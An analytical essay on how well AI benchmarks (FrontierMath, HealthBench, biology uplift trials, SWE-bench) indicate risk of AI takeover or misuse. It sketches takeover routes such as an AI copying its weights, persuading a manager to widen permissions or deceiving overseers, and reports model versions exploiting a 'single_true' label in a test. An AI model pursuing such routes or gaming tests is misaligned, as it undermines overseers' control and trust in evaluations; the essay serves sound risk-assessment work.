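FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI has used since late 2024 to test the strongest AI models. Unlike the tests of hacking or self-replication, it doesn't resemble any step in a takeover. If a FrontierMath score is evidence of danger at all, it's because skill at mathematics tends to come with other skills.

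### The problems and how Epoch marks them

More than 70 mathematicians helped develop FrontierMath, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The current edition, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in the fourth. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has published twelve problems and keeps the rest private.

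In May 2025 Epoch flew thirty researchers to Berkeley to write problems for Tier 4. One of them, Yang-Hui He, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that they had to invent problems a professional might work on or give to a very gifted graduate student. Each answer had to be a single exact number. A published sample by Ken Ono combines several advanced topics in number theory, and its answer is a whole number of about seventy digits.

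Numerical answers make the benchmark easy to grade because nobody has to read a proof, and a model has practically no chance of guessing a number of twenty digits or more. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that outputs its answer. Epoch ends a run at one million tokens. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

However, Epoch doesn't grade the reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how far such benchmarks test mathematical reasoning, since a model may reach the right answer through memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut. For example, it might compute some small cases, notice a formula and apply it to the large case without knowing why it holds. A shortcut that reliably gives right answers is still an ability, so this matters little for forecasting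 what AI systems can do. But a high score is weak evidence that a model reasons correctly on problems without an answer key.

### From three problems to forty

In July 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on Tier 4. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports 6.3% for o4-mini and 0% for most other leading models. A score of 6.3% would be three of the 48 problems that were private at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later run in which GPT-5 Pro solved six. In May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a Google system of that name had solved 23 out of 48, or 48%. Epoch entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them, but the system had no token limit.

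By the summer, Claude Fable had reached about 90%, according to Yang-Hui He. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that are now private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and says the model "saturates" the tier. Epoch originally described some of the problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades".

However, Epoch changed the test between the 48% and 97.6% scores. In June 2026 it released a new edition that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped another 12, so 42% of the problems had been faulty. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If every fault caused a right answer to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was a little over 60%, and the Google system's 23 correct answers were already about three quarters of that maximum. The real improvement between May and September was therefore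 probably much smaller than the rise in scores.

Some of the faults lowered models' scores, though others may not have. In January, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a fault in the marking program, and regrading gave GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 credit for a correct answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the June correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Without that correction, scores might have levelled off at around 60%, and many readers would have mistaken a fault in the answer key for a limit of AI. Such errors are worse for safety than inflated scores because they make a model look weaker than it is.

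Epoch used AI to help find the errors, which could introduce a bias. AI reviewers will most easily notice a wrong answer in the key when their own answer differs from it. They are more likely to miss an error they share with the key, and if that error survives, models would get credit for a wrong answer. Epoch had people review what the AI flagged, but that doesn't help with errors the AI never flagged.

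Yang-Hui He goes too far in concluding from the scores that AI can solve the generic research problem 90% of the time, in any branch of mathematics, if the problem is well defined. The writers chose problems whose answers they knew and could express as a number, which leaves out much of mathematics. In May 2026 Epoch gathered five hundred mathematicians and physicists in five cities to write problems that nobody had solved. By the autumn, AI alone had solved five of the 49 accepted problems, and people working with AI had solved another five. The tenth that AI solved alone is far below 90%, but it is still a remarkable result, because these problems may be harder than those in Tier 4 and some may have no solution within anyone's reach.

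### The argument for ignoring mathematics

A FrontierMath problem contains everything the solver needs and has one checkable answer, which somebody already knows. No step on any route to takeover meets all these conditions. An AI system trying to copy its weights to another computer would know only part of its situation, and there might be no way to succeed. If it tried to persuade a manager to widen its permissions, the manager could become suspicious. Breaking into a computer comes closest, because an attack either works or doesn't, but the attacker has no guarantee that a weakness exists.

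The research route does involve mathematics, for instance in designing better training methods, but someone first has to decide which questions are worth asking. FrontierMath supplies the questions, so it doesn't test the research judgement that METR found to lag behind programming.

A low FrontierMath score can't support a rule-out argument, since a takeover doesn't require solving such problems. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0% on Tier 4 in July 2025, yet Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* lists it among the five models whose scores lean most towards agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks in a simulated company. Judging its danger by its mathematics score would have missed these abilities, which are more relevant to an escape.

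### Why benchmark scores rise together

The opposing argument starts from the observation that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI compared benchmarks with enough models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

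Statisticians summarise such a pattern with a general factor, a single quantity that accounts for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first such factor, usually called general capability, accounted for about half of the variation between models. If it reflects a real underlying ability, a jump in mathematics scores may be an early sign that models have also become better at planning, hacking or AI research.

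The Epoch Capabilities Index puts a number on general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses for time horizons. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steep if a benchmark's problems are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so we can compare two models even if they have never taken the same test. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

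A model with one level of ability can score very differently on two tests. Epoch AI puts one version of GPT-5 mini at 142 on the index and reports scores of 78% on a mock school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. If both tests had a slope of 0.2 per point, their difficulties would be about 136 and 149. Under the formula, a model ten points stronger would then score about 96% on the competition and 63% on FrontierMath. The same gain in capability would add 18 percentage points to the competition score and 44 to the FrontierMath score.

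The formula also assumes that a strong enough model can score 100%. Many problems in the old FrontierMath had faults, so that was probably untrue, and the fit would have counted some of those faults as difficulty.

Ho and colleagues then compared capability with METR's time horizons, which are closer to what a takeover would need. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among models they had not used for the fit. FrontierMath scores alone accounted for 97%, but this is weaker evidence that mathematics matters than it seems. The figure rests on about ten models, and Ho and colleagues warn that so few can easily produce a high value. It was also the highest among 18 benchmarks, whose median was 62%. The top result in a noisy set is likely to be high partly by luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

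Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two abilities will correlate across models released over several years, much as height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren of different ages. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. Safety assessments usually have to compare models released within a few months of each other, and correlations among those may be weaker.

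### How much one score predicts about another

Suppose mathematics and AI research ability depend on general capability and nothing else links them. Put all three on a scale with mean zero and variance one, and let mathematics correlate with the general factor G at 0.9 and research ability at 0.8. These correlations are called loadings. Then

mathematics = 0.9 G + u

research = 0.8 G + v

where u and v are independent of G and of each other. Since mathematics and research have only G in common, their correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is almost exactly the median Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks. Squaring it gives 0.52, so a mathematics score explains about half of the variation in research ability.

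A mathematics score that explains half the variance in research ability still predicts that ability imprecisely. A model two standard deviations above average in mathematics would be expected to be 1.44 standard deviations above average in research. If everything follows a normal distribution, 95% of such models would be between 0.1 and 2.8 standard deviations above average. A model with that mathematics score is probably good at research, but it could be anything from ordinary to exceptional.

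In this example, G itself would be a better guide, since it explains 64% of the variation in research ability. Someone who knew G exactly would learn nothing more about research ability from the mathematics score. An index built from dozens of benchmarks is therefore a better guide than FrontierMath, and a direct test of research is better still. The indirect argument is most useful for abilities that have no good test of their own.

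The prediction's accuracy also depends on why a score has gone up. If a company trains its model on thousands of mathematics problems and raises its score from 2 to 3 without changing G, predicted research ability rises from 1.44 to 2.16, but real research ability stays the same. This is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. If the extra point had come from a rise in G, research ability would have gone up by about 0.9, but the mathematics score would still be 3.

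Such training also weakens the correlation across all models. If companies differ in how hard they train on mathematics, and this doubles the variance in mathematics scores, the correlation with research ability falls from 0.72 to 0.51. Mathematics scores would then explain only 26% of the variance in research ability.

How likely this is depends on where the general factor comes from. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that are good at many things and developers pay for each improvement. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores.

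Some evidence favours the contingent world. Besides the general factor, Epoch found a weaker second one, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models rank highest on it. Benchmarks of agentic work have positive weights on this factor, while FrontierMath Tier 4 has a weight of −0.26. So among models of equal general capability, those better at agentic tasks tend to be worse at advanced mathematics. Epoch notes that this factor is only borderline significant. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models scored above the index's predictions on a coding benchmark and below them on one involving images.

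Other evidence favours the deep world. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never trained on. Models also do one large programming task nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Factor analysis can't settle the question, because its results depend on which tests are included. *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one of which found three factors in language models and the other only one.

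Which of the two worlds we are in matters less for AI research than for deception. Companies want models that are good at mathematics and AI research, so both abilities will probably keep rising together even in the contingent world. Few customers want a model that is good at deceiving its overseers, so a mathematics score is informative about deception only if the deep explanation is at least partly right.

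Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general one, so readers can check whether a model is specialised. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its other results would suggest, so its mathematics score would overstate its other abilities. The general index can also mislead, because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, as Epoch concedes. There is some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights do this more aggressively. This could also affect the version of the index that Anthropic uses to measure its own progress.

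### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

If one factor drives so many scores, some safety benchmarks may be measuring it too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, using 26 chat models, including Llama-3 70B. They derived a general capability score from twelve ordinary benchmarks and calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks. Every benchmark in the table is scored so that higher means safer.

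| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
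| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report this correlation.

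The last row supports the indirect argument for mathematics. More capable models knew more that would be useful for making biological weapons, and the correlations for chemistry and cybersecurity were nearly as strong. A model's dangerous knowledge can therefore grow without anyone training it to be dangerous. However, the benchmark tests knowledge, and takeover also requires acting on it.

The sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI rows cover propensity, and they provide no evidence that stronger models behaved better. A high mathematics score is therefore not evidence that a model tends to behave well. Ren and colleagues warn against generalizing from this, because only measurement can show whether a particular test tracks capability.

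These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier. Epoch's later analyses of newer models and many more benchmarks again found one dominant factor in capabilities, but they didn't examine safety. The safety correlations may have changed since then, because training specifically against flattery or trick prompts can break the link between a safety score and capability, just as training on mathematics can for a mathematics score.

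### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch held back to test models on material their developer had not seen.

Many people learned of the arrangement only in January 2025, after OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the held-back problems. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. One reader urged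 Epoch to get that in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

The held-back problems allow a check for contamination that doesn't rely on the agreement. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, and Epoch AI reports that five of them were among those 20. The model solved a quarter of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and about a tenth of those it could. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see, though eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage from access.

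The arithmetic is more conclusive for GPT-6 Astra. The June correction removed seven problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 held-back ones remain. Astra missed only one private problem in the tier, so it solved at least 12 whose answers OpenAI had never seen, assuming that Epoch has kept them secret. Claude Fable scored about 90% even though Anthropic had no such arrangement with Epoch. Leaked answers therefore can't explain the rise in scores.

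As with METR's private tasks, keeping problems private doesn't stop a company from training on thousands of similar ones. OpenAI has an advantage because the problems it owns show exactly what kind of problem the benchmark contains, but any company can hire mathematicians to write more. Mathematics suits training on checkable answers better than almost any other subject. Yang-Hui He considers Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, the best checker. The numerical answers that let Epoch mark hundreds of problems easily would also let a company train on thousands.

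This training produces real mathematical ability, as the solutions to open problems confirm. An open problem has no known answer that could leak, so a company that aims at Epoch's newer benchmark can succeed only by producing new mathematics. But it could do so with a model that specialises in mathematics, and then even a solved conjecture would be little evidence of whether the same model could run a research programme or persuade a suspicious engineer to trust it.

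## HealthBench and a laboratory trial: medical and biological tests

Medical benchmarks measure how good a model's health advice is, and other tests measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The medical tests have almost no bearing on takeover, and the weapons tests bear mainly on human misuse. Researchers in both fields have also run randomised trials, in which people using a model did much worse than its test scores would suggest.

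### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It tests models on realistic conversations about health, using criteria written by physicians to judge the replies. According to OpenAI, the criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness and whether the model recognises that it needs more information or that the user should seek care. Another AI model checks each reply against the criteria and awards the points.

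A newer version, HealthBench Professional, tests how well models help clinicians. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built it, also had physicians from the relevant specialism answer every question, with web access and no time limit. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, lists scores of 43.7 out of 100 for these physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. These scores don't establish that the product gives better advice than a specialist because, according to the site, GPT-5.4 graded the physicians' answers, and a model may favour answers that resemble its own.

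The table gives recent scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI adjusts them for answer length, and the figures in brackets are the unadjusted scores. OpenAI corrected Astra's figures 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
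| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

The adjustment is there because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion, whether or not the extra text helps the reader. OpenAI takes 2,000 characters as the standard length, subtracts points from longer answers and adds points to shorter ones:

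adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000) / 500

For HealthBench, c is 2.99. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's 1,760, so GPT-5.5 leads by 1.5 points before the adjustment and Astra leads by 1.8 after it. If c had been below about 1.4, GPT-5.5 would have stayed ahead. A penalty for padding is sensible, but here the ranking of the two models depends on how much OpenAI values brevity.

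It also makes scores from different sources hard to compare. AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a list of published scores, put Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in October with 69.2%. That is 4.5 points above Astra's adjusted score but only one point above its unadjusted score. The two companies may not have made the same adjustment.

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, which presumably means that differences in score now come more from noise in the marking than from the quality of the advice. The test would then be saturated at around 58 out of 100. As with the faulty problems in the old FrontierMath, scores can level off far below the maximum even when the models have not reached the limit of their ability.

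No route to takeover requires a system to give sound advice about everyday health problems such as a fever. The closest connection is trust, since people who get good health advice from a system may come to rely on it for other things. But HealthBench measures the quality of the advice, not what a model could do with that trust. It also hardly measures differences in general capability among the newest models. Astra scored only 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet of the two only Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

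### When patients use the chatbot

HealthBench is also weaker evidence of medical benefit than its realistic conversations make it seem. It measures whether a reply meets physicians' criteria, but not how people act on it. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied how people act on such replies.

The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK, according to the publisher's press release, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers worked with doctors to draw up ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening haemorrhage, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*.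 Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as see a GP or call an ambulance.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure.

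A rough calculation shows how little has to go wrong to cause a drop that large. Suppose a participant names the condition only if they describe the case well enough, the model then identifies the condition, and they pick it out of the reply. If the model succeeds at its step 95% of the time and the participant succeeds at each of the other two 60% of the time, all three succeed in about 34% of cases.

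The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know what information the model needed and struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. The models also gave very different answers to slightly different questions. These problems don't arise when a benchmark supplies a complete, well-written question.

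The three models date from 2024, so the trial doesn't show that current chatbots are equally unhelpful. Developers now reward models for noticing when information is missing, which addresses one of the failures the trial found, and newer models may have closed part of the gap, but their HealthBench scores don't measure how much. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, wants developers to test such systems on diverse real users, as drug companies must do with new medicines.

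### Misuse and takeover

In misuse, a person uses a model to pursue a harmful aim, whereas in a takeover the aim is the AI system's own. Assessing these risks requires different evidence, even when both involve the same ability.

For misuse, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning what a person can do with a model that they couldn't do without it. The Oxford trial measured uplift in a harmless field and found none, although the models could answer correctly on their own. A would-be poisoner who leaves out important details and can't recognise bad advice would miss out on much of a model's knowledge in the same way. A system acting for itself doesn't depend on such a user, so for takeover the model's own score is a better guide to what it could work out, and poor results in a trial with human users are much less reassuring.

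Biology complicates this, because making a weapon takes physical work as well as knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves, while people still do the laboratory work. Automation may change that, but until it does, an AI system trying to obtain a weapon would have to persuade, pay or deceive people to get it made. It could look for skilled people, so a trial in which novices got little help from a model would understate the danger.

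Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments towards one. It focuses on the risk that agents make a weapon easier for people to build, or take dangerous steps on their own while pursuing a permitted research goal.

A high score on a weapons test is a strong reason to worry about catastrophe but only weak evidence that a takeover is likely, because a weapon alone doesn't give a system control. A system that depends on people to run power stations and make chips would damage its own supply of both electricity and chips by killing them. It might use a threat to force concessions, or a disaster to weaken those who would resist it, but it would still need the planning, deception and access that other routes require,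 so weapons acquisition doesn't belong to any one route to takeover.

### Written tests and the laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much models help novices with biology, and they point in different directions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex experiments on eight sets of problems, done entirely on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which probably skews the comparison in the novices' favor. As in the Oxford trial, models working alone often did better than the people using them.

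The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. Its 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They had equipment and materials but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

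The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

There were too few successes for this difference to be meaningful. Two more in the first group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

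Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. In an analysis they chose after seeing the data, their best estimate was that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is well below the fourfold gain in the computer study.

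The result surprised people who knew the field. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict it. Their median forecast was a 27% success rate with models and 12% without. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40% and 30%. After the forecasters learned the outcome, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak of human origin in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change is small because most of that risk doesn't depend on whether a 2025 chatbot helps beginners.

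### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used models from roughly the same months, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique.

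A novice may also fail to use a model well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more didn't do better, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The models may also have been wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a new analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The analysis found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

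How long the trial's result stays true depends on which explanation is right. If participants mainly lacked manual skill, the result may hold for years, because a better chatbot won't supply much of that skill. If they lacked correct advice, the result could already be out of date. The new analysis makes the second explanation more likely than it seemed in February, but only another trial can show whether better advice leads to more successes in the laboratory.

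Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience was never much of a safeguard because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since five people with no teacher and no AI completed the core tasks within eight weeks. But they had a laboratory full of materials, and the researchers had split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. Someone working in secret would have to arrange the laboratory, the materials and the division of the work as well.

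Another weakness of written tests is that their difficulty depends heavily on their format. In 2024, o1-preview scored 75% on multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory instructions. OpenAI has since rewritten 108 questions of this kind so that the model must supply the answer itself. Astra, a far stronger model, scores 41% on those, below the 54% threshold that OpenAI set from the results of good human experts.

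### Judging newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested were more than a year old when Astra came out, and companies rely mostly on other evidence to judge later models.

As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It cites experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, but the scores it reports come from four written tests. Astra passed the threshold on three, and OpenAI thinks two of those may be saturated. It says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

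On one of these tests, whether Astra reaches the 80% threshold depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, or 63%. When OpenAI also counted the 16 refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 54, or 90%. Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the threshold. It probably could have, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless it refused mainly the hardest questions. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on Astra's score, which is necessary for ruling out a capability.

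A second group of OpenAI's tests covers the design of new threats. In one of them, the model had to find the working designs among five candidates without being told how many there were. OpenAI found from the transcripts that some intermediate versions of the model had inferred that there was only one, because the label of a setting in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

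In July 2026, Anthropic reached a similar position on Claude Opus 5, which it treats as having abilities relevant to making known weapons but not to creating new ones. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's judgement on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more studies with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

More trials would help, but they take too long to run before every release. One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether results on the written tests still support the conclusions people draw from them. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than he says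 LAB-Bench cost. His proposal depends on companies being able to tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, which doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Who would want to move these scores

OpenAI uses HealthBench scores to present each new version of ChatGPT as better at health, which helps to sell the product. It also created the test, trains the models being tested and chose the penalty for length. The penalty reduces the benefit of padding, but it also rewards answers shorter than 2,000 characters, so a developer could gain points by training for brevity. OpenAI doesn't tell its models about the penalty, but a developer who picks the version with the best adjusted score would still favour short answers.

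Developers have little commercial reason to raise a model's score on a weapons test, and a high score can oblige them to add costly safeguards, so the greater risk is a score that is too low. The score may still rise as a side effect, because companies want to sell models to biologists, and a model that can troubleshoot an experiment on a medicine can often do the same for something dangerous. Such a rise reflects real ability, so it isn't a reason to discount the score.

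A trial with human participants is much harder to train for, since each one takes weeks and produces a handful of successes. But a company can get a reassuring result by making the trial too small. If a model doubled the odds of success, about two in three trials with the laboratory study's statistical power would still report no significant effect. There is no sign that anyone made that study too small on purpose. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance and expected far more people to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, was one of two funders on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. A company that runs its own trial, however, can choose the number of participants, how much training they get and how long they have, and each of these choices can hide a real effect.

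## SWE-bench Verified and Chatbot Arena: public scores that developers competed on

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. The leading developers competed for the top score on both. Programming skill matters for the research and escape routes to takeover, and OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety assessments. Winning votes on Chatbot Arena has little to do with takeover, but the dispute over its rankings is the best-documented case of developers testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score.

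### A bug report, a patch and hidden tests

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. Programmers propose code changes, called pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

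The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write a patch, a set of edits to that code. The human-written patches changed about 33 lines on average. A program applies the model's patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some tests check that the patch resolves the issue, and usually dozens more check that it has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

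In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Part of the failure came from the harness. Claude 2 couldn't browse the code, so a search program chose files for it, and in about 65% of tasks it found none of the files that the human developer had changed. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the right files, it solved only 4.8%. A model that fails at routine repairs even with that help cannot do much AI research by itself, so at the time the benchmark supported a rule-out argument for the research route.

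### Why OpenAI built a cleaner version

OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks independently was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. If a test understated this ability, OpenAI could place a model in too low a risk category.

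SWE-bench scores understated models' ability to solve software problems. In one task, for example, the model is given a report that a software library ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model never sees. OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, and dropped the 68.3% in which at least one of the three found a serious fault. It then chose the 500 tasks that make up SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

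GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which removed faulty tasks. The harness affected scores even more than the faulty tasks did. On a smaller, easier version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. A safety assessment that relied on the early harness would have missed about nine tenths of the tasks the model could solve with the better one.

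Most tasks are short. The programmers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. So even a perfect score would show little about a model's ability to work independently for long stretches, which a takeover requires.

### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified became the gold standard for AI coding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, and American and Chinese companies competed for small leads on it. Some of those leads depended on the set-up. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on the benchmark himself and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. OpenAI had changed the set-up, which Reiter thinks was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other models meaningless.

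By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

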